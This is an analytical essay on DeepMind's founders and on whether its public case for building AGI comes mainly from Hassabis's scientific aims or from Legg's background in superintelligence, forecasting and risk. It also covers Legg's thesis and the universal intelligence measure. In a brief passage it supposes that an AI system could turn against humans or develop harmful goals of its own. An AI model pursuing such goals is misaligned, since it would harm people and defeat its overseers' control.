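# DeepMind's "solve intelligence" mission and the sources of its public case for AGI

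## DeepMind, its founders and the two reasons given for building AGI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and as Google DeepMind it now builds Gemini, the models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. From the start, the founders aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can.

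The founders and their chroniclers repeatedly give two reasons for this aim. Hassabis usually presents AGI as a tool for scientific discovery and for understanding the mind (the science framing). Legg came to AGI through theories about machines far cleverer than people, and he has long held that it could cause catastrophe unless its makers take care to make it safe (the risk framing). On its face, the risk framing is a reason not to build AGI. It supports building AGI only if one also assumes that somebody will build it sooner or later, and that it had better be people who worry about the risk.

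### The founders

Hassabis grew up in North London, the son of a Greek Cypriot father and a Chinese Singaporean mother. According to Mallaby's (2026) biography, *The Infinity Machine*, he was a chess prodigy who turned down a seven-figure offer before he was eighteen. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the offer came from the head of the games studio where Hassabis had written the software for Theme Park, which sold more than five million copies. Hassabis instead studied computer science at Cambridge, then started a games company, Elixir Studios, which failed. He went on to take a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL), on memory and imagination. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation published by Hassabis and Manyika (2026), Hassabis says he began his career thinking of himself as an engineer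 and realised that he worked best as a scientist only after he started on neuroscience.

Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer. A 2023 profile in TIME traces his expectations about AGI to reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book of forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2003 he went back to university for a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. His thesis was titled "Machine Super Intelligence", and he then won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to a 2009 talk notice on Lecture List. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, was a nonprofit that promoted concern about superintelligence in the 2000s and ran the Singularity Summit conferences. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term AGI in 1997, but Legg came up with the term independently in 2002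 and popularised it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel. Legg met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at UCL, and became DeepMind's chief scientist. In job interviews he would bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what harm it might do, partly to see how applicants reacted.

Suleyman followed neither of these routes. TIME describes him as a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. By Mallaby's account, he dropped out of Oxford and set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, which tried to prevent suicides among young British Muslims in the years after the Iraq War. At DeepMind he became head of applied AI. Of its leaders, he was also the keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He now runs AI at Microsoft. Arguments about Hassabis and Legg tend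 to leave Suleyman out, which may be a mistake. TIME gives the founding mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve humanity's problems. The second part may reflect his influence, since "humanity's problems" sounds more like an activist's phrase than a physicist's, but this is only a guess from the wording.

### Main dates

- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
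- January 2014: Google buys the company, for £400 million by Mallaby's figure.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game with about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many for any computer to search one by one.
- 2020: Hassabis and John Jumper present AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids.
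- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.
- 2024: Hassabis receives a quarter of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction", in the words of the citation that Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis* reproduces.
- August 2026: Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over the running of Google DeepMind, and Hassabis becomes its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff.

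### What the terms mean

Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than "practically any cognitive task". In the conversation with Manyika he defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, reasoning that the brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. He suggests testing for it by training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could do nearly all office work and still fail this test. The definition already leans towards the science framing, because the decisive evidence for AGI would be a scientific discovery.

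Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a system could count as AGI without being superintelligent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Mallaby described two ways AI might cause a disaster on that scale. People with bad intentions could use a powerful system for, say, a cyberattack that freezes a country's infrastructure, or the system could itself turn against humans. Legg's safety team at DeepMind works on preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own.

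DeepMind's early research combined two machine learning methods, deep learning and reinforcement learning. In deep learning, an algorithm runs large numbers of examples through a neural network with many layers and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until the outputs fit. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, so that it improves by trial and error. Mallaby compares deep learning to reading every book in the Library of Congress, and reinforcement learning to learning about gravity by picking up a glass.

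DeepMind's first big result was DQN, a program that combined deep learning and reinforcement learning to play Atari video games. In Pong, a simple bat-and-ball game, DQN received only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen; the programmers did not tell it where the ball was. It used deep learning to find patterns in the pixels and reinforcement learning, with points as the reward, to learn which moves to make. For weeks or months DQN lost every game 21–0. Then it won a point, and before long it was winning whole games.

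### The two-step mission and three views of it

Hassabis recalled DeepMind's original business plan in a 2026 conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) wrote up for the university's business school: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said the venture capitalists who heard it were confused.

Hassabis now says that "solve intelligence" meant "build AGI", though it could easily be read as the neuroscientist's ambition to "explain how minds work". Ideally, the founders would come to understand the nature of intelligence on the way, and AGI might afterwards help with consciousness, creativity and dreaming. Neither this step nor the next, solving "everything else", mentions danger. By "everything else" Hassabis specifically meant science and medicine, though he thinks the phrase now covers much more.

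DeepMind and its leaders have told outsiders a good deal about what AGI is, why to build it and when it may come. There are at least three views of where this public AGI story comes from:

- The story is mainly Hassabis's science framing. He wanted answers to the big questions about nature and the mind, and AGI was the instrument he thought would get them.
- The story rests on Legg's background in superintelligence and risk. Without the idea that machines could soon outstrip people, and that this might end badly, there would have been no reason to found a company around AGI in 2010.
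- Hassabis and Legg had one project and described it differently to different audiences. Talk of science suited the public and talk of superintelligence suited a small circle of believers, but the plan was the same.

Few people hold any of these views in so pure a form. Mallaby comes closest to putting Hassabis's science at the centre. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". The Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* of the same biography gives more prominence to Legg, presenting him as Hassabis's link to a scene that included Kurzweil, Hutter and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute.

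Mallaby's own text also gives some support to the single-project view. In a passage quoted by the LessWrong reviewer, he writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton", one group building AGI without rivals, gave the best chance of a safe outcome. If that is right, Hassabis accepted a fair part of the risk framing while talking mostly about science. However, almost any mixture of statements seems to fit the single-project view, so it needs evidence that the founders agreed on the plan during the same years that they described it differently.

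### Three things "came from" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what the question means. On one reading, it is about where the founders' own belief in AGI came from. Hassabis dates his to his teens, and mentions science fiction, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman. Legg dates his to reading Kurzweil while working as an engineer. On these accounts, each man believed in AGI well before they met in 2009, so neither got the belief from the other. Legg may still have changed Hassabis's mind about how soon AGI would come or how dangerous it would be.

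*The Infinity Man*, a review in the newsletter The Chip Letter, includes Hassabis's remark to Mallaby that he started a company because he would not have had the resources in academia. The first substantial money came from the investor Peter Thiel, whom Hassabis met, by Mallaby's account, at a Singularity conference in San Francisco. So Legg's intellectual circle could have been essential to DeepMind's existence even if it had no influence on Hassabis's reasons for building AGI.

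Hassabis spoke publicly much more than Legg did. When Legg was 43 and DeepMind had about 400 employees, NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* noted that he gave significantly fewer talks and far fewer quotes to journalists than Hassabis or Suleyman. In 2023, TIME still described him as keeping a low profile. The emphasis on science that the public heard may therefore reflect who was speaking more than why the company existed.

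Hassabis may have believed in AGI since his teens, raised money from people who expected a superintelligence, and then told the public about proteins. These three claims can all be true, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others, and the founders' accounts may differ on each.

### How far to trust the accounts

Much of what people say about 2010 comes from memory. Hassabis explained "solve intelligence" to the Stanford audience sixteen years after the pitch. By then he had a Nobel Prize for science done with AI and a natural tendency to see the whole thing as one plan, which could affect even a sincere account. In the same conversation he said that DQN had gone without a point at Pong for what felt like six months, then added that maybe it was only two. If he could misremember a length of time by that much, he could probably also misremember how much each of his motives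 mattered.

Legg's recollections are better documented than Hassabis's. He told TIME in 2023 that he had formed his forecast of human-level AI more than two decades earlier. He had given the same forecast in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, which at least shows that he did not invent it after the recent boom. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described a talk on machine superintelligence that Legg had given two days earlier to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The last of its 43 slides set out a scenario for the early 2020s. Wood's post predates DeepMind, so the company's later history cannot have influenced it. The evidence for Hassabis's teenage ambitions is largely his own testimony, given decades later. This does not mean that Legg mattered more, since theses and public lectures leave better records than a teenager's reading of science fiction.

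Mallaby's biography is the fullest account of the company. He spent nearly four years on it and spoke to about a hundred people besides Hassabis, including rivals and the estranged Suleyman. He also included a chapter that Hassabis disliked, about Hassabis's long attempt to get DeepMind out of Google.

But the book rests on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. The Chip Letter's reviewer says it is not hagiography but suspects that Mallaby got a little too close to Hassabis during their meetings in a North London pub. In a review also titled *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a popular-science blogger called Mallaby a "huge" fan and objected that readers would come away thinking AlphaFold had predicted every protein perfectly. The book also has small slips, such as "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" for the Future of Humanity Institute, which the LessWrong reviewer caught. Reviewers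 make mistakes too. A *Book review* on the blog Digitopoly dates DeepMind's sale to Google to 2013, while Mallaby and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Pioneer of artificial intelligence technology and challenging domains* give 2014.

Slips of this kind hardly affect the question of motive, but Mallaby's reliance on Hassabis does. Mallaby is a good source for what Hassabis says about himself, and for events at which several of his interviewees were present, but a weaker one for why Hassabis did what he did in 2010. At the book launch, Mallaby tried to show that he had not simply accepted Hassabis's story about caring for safety. He described a friend, a publisher with no technical background, who had met Hassabis at a children's birthday party and explained to him how to improve his AI. Hassabis told the friend it was a very good idea. The anecdote is decent evidence of Hassabis's politeness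 but has very little bearing on why he wanted to build AGI.

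## The case that the story is Hassabis's: AGI as a tool for science

Hassabis has often explained in his own words why he wanted to build AGI. The fullest version is in McDowell's transcript of the Stanford conversation, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Science has too many big questions, such as the nature of time and of reality, for one person to tackle in a lifetime.
2. New tools would let the best scientists make much faster progress on all of them.
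3. The most widely useful tool would be a general learning system, since one could apply it to almost anything.
4. So build that first.

Each step needs a premise that Hassabis tends not to emphasise. The first step assumes that the big questions remain unsolved because too little intelligence has been applied to them. Physics was his favourite subject at school. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Sir Demis Hassabis*, he said that in his late teens he read *Dreams of a Final Theory*, the physicist Steven Weinberg's book about the search for a theory of everything. The physicists seemed to be making hardly any progress, and he concluded that "maybe what was needed was more intelligence". But more intelligence may not help much in a field that already has many brilliant people and lacks measurements.

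Step two assumes that very different fields face the same obstacle. In the Financial Times' *The mind in the machine* (2017), Hassabis argued that climate change, macroeconomics and Alzheimer's disease are now so complex that even the best scientists struggle to master the details. If the obstacle is how much a human mind can take in, one tool could reduce it in every field.

Step three requires nature to be learnable. Hassabis defends this in his conversation with Manyika, published in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus*. He argues that things that last, such as a cell, a mountain or a planet's orbit, have a stable structure, so they should contain patterns that a neural network can learn. He suspects there are exceptions, including some problems that no ordinary computer can solve in a practical amount of time.

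Step four is about timing. Suppose a question would take *T* years to answer directly, building AGI would take *B* years, and AGI would then make the work *k* times faster. Building AGI first is quicker if *B* + *T*/*k* is less than *T*. According to an unofficial transcript on the site Versolexis, Hassabis told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that in 2010 DeepMind expected AGI to take around 20 years. In *Daedalus* he guesses that AI tools might make scientists ten or a hundred times more efficient. If *B* is 20 and *k* is 10, building AGI first is quicker for any question that would otherwise take more than about 22 years.

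Hassabis sees little progress in over fifty years on the nature of time and gravity, so these questions would pass easily. A single new drug would not pass at any value of *k*, because developing one already takes about ten years. The case for building AGI first is therefore much better for fundamental physics than for medicine, though Hassabis now expects the most important benefits in medicine.

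### What he said, and when

One of Hassabis's earliest dated statements appears in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), published on 12 August 2010, two days before he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He wanted to find the algorithms that the brain uses and implement them in silicon. One of his examples was how a mind gets from seeing an image to an abstract idea, such as what a city is. The article does not quote him on using AGI for science or for any other purpose.

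That is weak evidence that he had no purpose in mind, since readers of a site named after Kurzweil probably wanted to hear how to build AGI and already believed it would be useful. But the evidence for a 2010 version of "solve everything else" depends on Hassabis's later recollections.

By 2015 he was using the two-step line in public. At a Google Zeitgeist event that year, International Business Times (2015) reported, he said the idea behind DeepMind was "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", with more than 100 PhDs working on it. The comparison suits the first step well because Apollo had one very hard target, many experts and an obvious moment of success. It suits the second step less well because the Moon landing was not intended as a way to solve everything else.

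Hassabis has since cited other models. In a telephone interview with Nobel Prize Outreach just after his prize, he said that Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, had inspired him. At Stanford he said that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Apollo was one side of a race, and he now regrets that AGI has become a race too. The later models are noticeably more academic, though it would be a mistake to read too much into a metaphor.

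In the 2015 speech he also described AGI more modestly, as a process that turns unstructured information into "actionable knowledge". He did this partly to explain why DeepMind fitted with Google, whose mission is to organise the world's information. He used almost the same words when he spoke to the Academy of Achievement about helping astronomers find planets and physicists detect particles. Such a machine would be extremely useful, but it sounds more like a very good research assistant than a scientist like Einstein.

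The core of the argument had hardly changed by 2026. In *Daedalus* Hassabis says that as a child he was "haunted" by questions about reality and consciousness, and he still calls AI potentially the ultimate tool for advancing knowledge. Most of what he has added concerns AGI's consequences. He hopes that by 2050 people will be discussing how to live with "radical abundance". At Stanford he also talked about productivity and a world after scarcity, in which people travel to the stars and use the resources of the solar system. He estimated that AGI's effect would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and would arrive ten times faster.

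He had also said at a Google event that week that people would look back on 2026 as a time when they stood "in the foothills of the singularity". He told the Stanford audience that by "singularity" he meant the new era that would come with AGI. By August, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was repeating the phrase to staff.

Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved closer over the same months. At Davos early in the year, he told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that AGI was five to ten years away. At Stanford he said it was only a few years away, and in the August note he and Pichai sent to staff, he said he felt it was "close at hand".

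Hassabis now presents science as an answer to AI's bad publicity as well as an aim. When the Stanford president, Jonathan Levin, raised the public's dislike of AI, Hassabis answered that the industry had to demonstrate benefits and stop talking about them in the hypothetical. He said there should be twenty AlphaFolds and that companies should actually cure cancer. In August he wrote that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world", and that curing diseases was the best way to do it. This doesn't make the aim insincere, but his statements from before AI became unpopular are better evidence for it.

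### AGI as something to compare with the mind

Hassabis also sees a second scientific use for AGI, as something to study. He suggested comparing it with the human mind in the 2015 speech, and later explained the idea more clearly to the mathematician Hannah Fry, according to another unofficial transcript on Versolexis. His idea is to build AGI, treat it as a simulation of the mind, and compare it with the real mind to see what is missing, which might be what is special about people.

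The idea depends on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Hassabis thinks the brain is roughly a machine of this kind. If he is right, a good enough AGI should be able to do whatever a mind does. If engineers tried everything and still could not reproduce some ability, that would be some evidence that the mind does more than ordinary computation, though the engineers might just not have been good enough.

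Hassabis's suggestion that creativity might turn out to be missing from AGI also conflicts with his own definition, by which a machine without creativity would not be AGI. Whatever is missing would have to be something other than an ability. Consciousness is the obvious candidate, but it is also the hardest to check, since people disagree about how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

Hassabis has a sensible enough answer to this. At Stanford he recommended building the first AGI systems purely as tools, then using them to work out a rigorous definition of consciousness, and only then letting society decide whether to build machines that seem conscious. He thinks intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, and that current systems are not conscious.

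This second aim gets less attention than curing diseases, but it may be better evidence of a scientific motive. A neuroscientist could want to build AGI for this reason even if it never cured a disease.

### Chess, games and the plan for a company

The biographical evidence begins with a chess tournament in Liechtenstein when Hassabis was about 13 and planning to become world champion. He told the Academy of Achievement that he lost a game lasting ten hours or more, he thinks to the Danish champion, and then went for a long walk in the mountains. On the walk he wondered whether a room full of such bright people ought to be using their minds to "solve cancer or something", and he decided to move away from competitive chess.

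He already had a computer, which he had bought at eight with chess winnings. One of his first programs played the board game Othello well enough to beat his younger brother. He was impressed that he could set the machine a problem, go to sleep and find the answer in the morning. It seemed to him a "magical extension of the mind", which is close to the later idea of AI as a tool for scientists.

Hassabis first worked on AI professionally in games. Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, reports that Bullfrog, the studio behind Theme Park, paid the teenage Hassabis £200 a week in brown envelopes because he was too young to employ legally. At 16 he worked on a simple AI that made Theme Park respond to how people played it. From then on, he told Whipple, it was "a pretty coordinated plan", and he always had a company like DeepMind in mind. He would learn the theory at Cambridge,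 learn to run a company by starting his own games studio, and get ideas from outside computer science through a PhD in neuroscience.

The IBM computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which happened while Hassabis was a student at Cambridge, also helps to explain why he wanted AI to be general. He recalled at Stanford that he found Kasparov's brain more impressive than the machine. Kasparov could compete with Deep Blue on nearly equal terms and could also speak five languages and drive a car. On this account, Hassabis cared about generality because he admired human minds, and his interest didn't depend on a theory of machines overtaking them.

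The plan is suspiciously tidy, though. In Whipple's telling, Hassabis closed his games studio once he had learnt enough about business, but the studio in fact failed, which is unlikely to have been part of a plan. In the 2010 report's simpler account, he decided in 2005, the year he liquidated the studio, to move from narrow AI for games to the bigger challenge of AGI. He may have wanted to build AGI since he was 16 and taken the chance when the studio failed, or the failure may have turned an old interest into a plan.

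This makes little difference to the question of who influenced whom, because even 2005 is four years before Hassabis met Legg. The Kurzweil Library published that date in 2010, when DeepMind had no successes that could have tempted him to embellish the story.

### Does science need general AI?

Hassabis himself has given good reasons to doubt the case for AGI as a tool for science. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote that scientists were already using AI to make great progress in nearly every field, which they called "science at digital speed". Nobody had built AGI by then, and their main example, AlphaFold, is specialised for proteins.

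At Stanford he went further, conceding that in his CERN version of history AGI would have arrived perhaps ten years later, but people would not have had to wait for the benefits. Researchers would have used parts of the work to build specialised systems for curing diseases. If that is true, curing diseases is a reason to build specialised systems, but not much of a reason to hurry towards AGI.

One reply he gives is that the two kinds of work overlap. AlphaFold uses many of the same ideas as general systems, so a laboratory working towards AGI will produce specialised tools along the way. This seems right, but it leaves open whether anyone needs the finished AGI.

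A better reply comes from the three conditions Hassabis gives in *Daedalus* for a problem to suit current methods. The problem must involve searching an enormous space of possible combinations. It must have enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can produce more. It must also have a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as a game score. Predicting a protein's shape meets all three conditions, but "What is time?" meets none as it stands, because nobody can list the possible answers or say how to score one. Progress would probably begin with a better question, and Hassabis thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He told Kantrowitz that devising a new theory of physics is much harder than solving a set problem like protein folding.

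So specialised tools may well be enough for much of medicine but not for the questions that first motivated Hassabis. They would also be of little use for his second aim, because comparing AlphaFold with a human mind would reveal very little about the mind.

This reply makes it hard to call AGI a tool. Just after winning the Nobel Prize, Hassabis said that the right question or hypothesis still had to come from the human scientist. In *Daedalus* he expects that to hold for the next decade or so, after which AI systems may become more like collaborators. But a system that passed his general relativity test would have come up with the hypothesis itself, as Einstein did, as well as doing the calculations. "The ultimate tool for science" is a good description of the systems that come before AGI, but "scientist" would be more accurate for AGI as he defines it.

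### Is intelligence what holds discovery back?

"Solve everything else" also assumes that discovery is slow because intelligence is scarce. If scientists are mostly waiting for experiments, data or money, the same limits will hold back a more intelligent machine.

Drug development is the clearest case. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says that it takes about ten years and billions of dollars to get from a disease target to a drug on the market, and that only about 10% of candidates succeed. He proposes searching for drugs on computers, which he reckons is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in a laboratory, and using the laboratory to check the results. He accepts that human trials will still be necessary.

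Suppose, for illustration, that trials take up half of the ten years. Even if a machine designed the perfect molecule instantly, the trials would still take five years, and *k* in the earlier sum could never be more than 2. Hassabis could fairly answer that better molecules would fail less often, so fewer trials would be wasted. Fewer failures would probably help more than faster design.

Hassabis hopes to move more experiments onto computers. For over twenty years he has dreamed of a virtual cell, a simulation realistic enough for biologists to experiment on. But someone still has to make the measurements that show whether the simulation is right. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Hassabis points out that most people thought this was too little data, so clever methods can evidently make up for some missing data, but not all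 of it. Physicists have no comparable stock of measurements showing how gravity fits with quantum theory.

Even in AI research, intelligence may not be the main limit. When Stebbings asked him about the biggest bottlenecks, Hassabis named computing power.

The benefits also depend on institutions. A Stanford student asked how they would reach Africa and other poor regions, and Hassabis agreed that drug companies neglect some diseases because curing them is unprofitable. He hopes that Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-design company he runs, will cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. The company could then use the profits from some drugs to pay for cures that earn nothing. This could work, provided that clinical trials get cheaper too.

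He gave Whipple a more general answer in 2018, saying that problems like climate change need an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and that he saw little sign of the first. So he is betting that technology is easier to improve than people and institutions, without denying that they get in the way. The bet looks reasonable for cheap energy or new medicines, but less so for macroeconomics, which was on his list in 2017, because economic policy is partly an argument about who should get what.

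Taken literally, "solve everything else" is therefore too strong. But step two only requires intelligence to be one important limit in most fields, which is plausible. Even if *k* were only 2, building AGI first would be faster for any question that would otherwise take more than 40 years to answer, and the big questions in physics may well take that long.

### What the Hassabis view has to show

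The public AGI story is Hassabis's if its argument is his own and no essential part of it came from people who were worried about superintelligence, even if the argument is unsound.

The evidence that the motive was Hassabis's own is fairly good. He was aiming at AGI by 2005 at the latest, and his stated reasons come from physics, chess and curiosity about the mind. Most of the vocabulary, such as "the big questions", "the ultimate tool" and "Apollo", is also his, or at least comes from science. "AGI" is the awkward exception, since Legg helped to popularise the term. Hassabis also credits Legg's blog posts when he discusses the 20-year forecast. A defender of this view would say that Legg supplied a name and a date for something Hassabis already wanted to do. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have spent his life on AI in any case, in academia if necessary.

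Hassabis also made the speeches. On this view, he could have given the 2015 Apollo talk more or less unchanged even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

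## The case that the story is Legg's: superintelligence, forecasts and risk

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said he came to believe in AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Legg reasoned that an algorithm that kept improving with more of both would become more valuable every year. People would therefore look hard for such algorithms and very likely find some, and each success would attract more investment. He reckoned that by the 2020s it should be possible to train a system on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected "big things" to start happening then.

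Legg's argument is weakest where it moves from people wanting an algorithm to their finding it, since people have wanted many things for centuries without getting them. The argument has still held up well. Unlike Hassabis's, it doesn't depend on physics or the nature of the mind, and it gives no reason to want AGI, which suggests that Legg started out expecting AGI and Hassabis wanting it.

### From software to theory

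Legg worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialised in AI, and one of his bosses was Goertzel, according to Lecture List. TIME reports that Legg took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university. After his doctorate in Lugano he did a postdoc there in finance, according to NZEDGE, and he also worked at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. He and Hassabis were both studying the brain when they met in 2009.

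Legg (2008) called the title of his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, "deliberately provocative", because researchers treated the idea of superintelligent machines as almost taboo. Most of the thesis is mathematics about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised by extending Ray Solomonoff's prediction method from the 1960s. Solomonoff's method takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives the short ones most of the weight, and combines their predictions of what comes next. AIXI adds actions and rewards, and chooses the actions that the weighted programs predict will earn the most reward.

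Hutter proved that AIXI ends up behaving optimally wherever a general agent can, but it needs infinite computing power. Legg admitted that attempts to scale it down had produced no practical algorithm that mainstream researchers used. Discouragingly, he also showed that a program that could learn to predict every sequence up to even a moderate level of complexity would have to be very complex itself.

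In the last chapter he considered whether anyone could build such a thing. The human brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 75 metres per second, and about four million times faster along the wires of a microchip. He concluded that if the brain is a machine, it is certainly not the most intelligent machine possible. That seems right, but it only shows that physics allows superintelligence. Legg conceded that designing a superintelligent machine could be beyond human ability.

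Legg discussed danger mainly in the final two or three pages. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". The result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Legg did not describe the nightmare or how it would come about. He argued that people should start work on the ethical questions immediately, because the effects would be enormous, there was at least a small chance of them in the foreseeable future, and societies take a long time to settle such questions.

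Legg also called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute had its own reasons to like Legg's subject, since AIXI was the only comprehensive mathematical theory of superintelligence and the institute listed a work by Hutter among its core readings. The prize for Legg's thesis therefore shows that people worried about superintelligence found his theory useful, but it is weaker evidence of how worried he was himself. The closing pages of the thesis are better evidence, because he wrote them two years before DeepMind existed.

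### A definition of the goal

If AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, one can turn the theory round and use it to measure other agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this. Their informal idea is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. The formal version is:

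Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments, with each reward multiplied by 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

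Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities 2 and 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A can expect rewards of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one. Agent B can expect 0.4 and 1.0.

- Agent A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.228
- Agent B: 0.4 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.131

A ranks as more intelligent, even though B has the higher unweighted average (0.7 against 0.5). B's perfect score in the complex environment adds very little to its total, and its mediocre score in the simple one keeps that total low.

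Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general way to find the shortest program for each. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to tell that they will never finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means roughly that a computer can get closer and closer to the answer, but nobody can tell how close it is.

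The weights are also a problem because a program's length depends on the language used to write it, which theorists call the reference machine, and the theory leaves this choice open. If a different language gave the first environment a complexity of 5 and the second a complexity of 2, agent A would score about 0.053 and agent B about 0.263, reversing their ranking. Legg told Patel that this was an unresolved part of the whole problem.

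*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It accepts that it is sensible to tie intelligence to performance across many environments, but argues that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, does not justify weighting those environments by simplicity. I think the objection is fair, though limited.

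 A preference for simple explanations does not obviously imply that simple tasks should count for more in a test of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence to be formal, objective and, ideally, usable as a practical test. Theirs is formal, but it is not fully objective because it leaves the choice of language open, and only approximations of it can be used as a practical test.

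Even so, it gave DeepMind a definition of its goal. Legg and Veness published their paper about a year after the company's founding, and Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines could not reliably measure progress. Their measure suggests that decent results across a great many tasks represent more progress than brilliance at one. Hassabis already valued generality, so Legg's contribution was to make the idea precise.

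Legg has since moved some way towards Hassabis. He told Patel that the natural way to settle the open choice is to emphasise environments like the ones people live in and use human intelligence as the reference point. To test for AGI in practice, he would now give a machine a broad set of cognitive tasks, then search deliberately for anything that people can typically do and it can't. If the search found nothing, he would count the machine as AGI for all practical purposes. This is a lower bar than rediscovering general relativity, which most people could not do.

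### The date

Legg's accounts of his AGI forecast, which is famous for not changing, differ slightly. He told TIME that from the start he had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. But in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written at the end of 2009, he said his prediction for the past ten years had been 2025. He arrived at 2028 when he tried to be more systematic. His single most likely year was still 2025, but the chance of AGI arriving in the 2030s pulled the average up to 2028. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

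The reasons Legg gave in 2009 also differ from the ones he gave Patel. In the 2009 post he wrote about computing power and neuroscience, but not the growth of data. He expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second by 2020, and concluded that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how reinforcement learning works in the brain. The cortex would be much harder to understand, but he guessed that machine learning researchers would come up with a substitute within ten years.

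One reader said that 90% confidence in such a narrow range needed explaining, given how many clever people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. When the reader named an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," so he evidently did not see an early date as good news.

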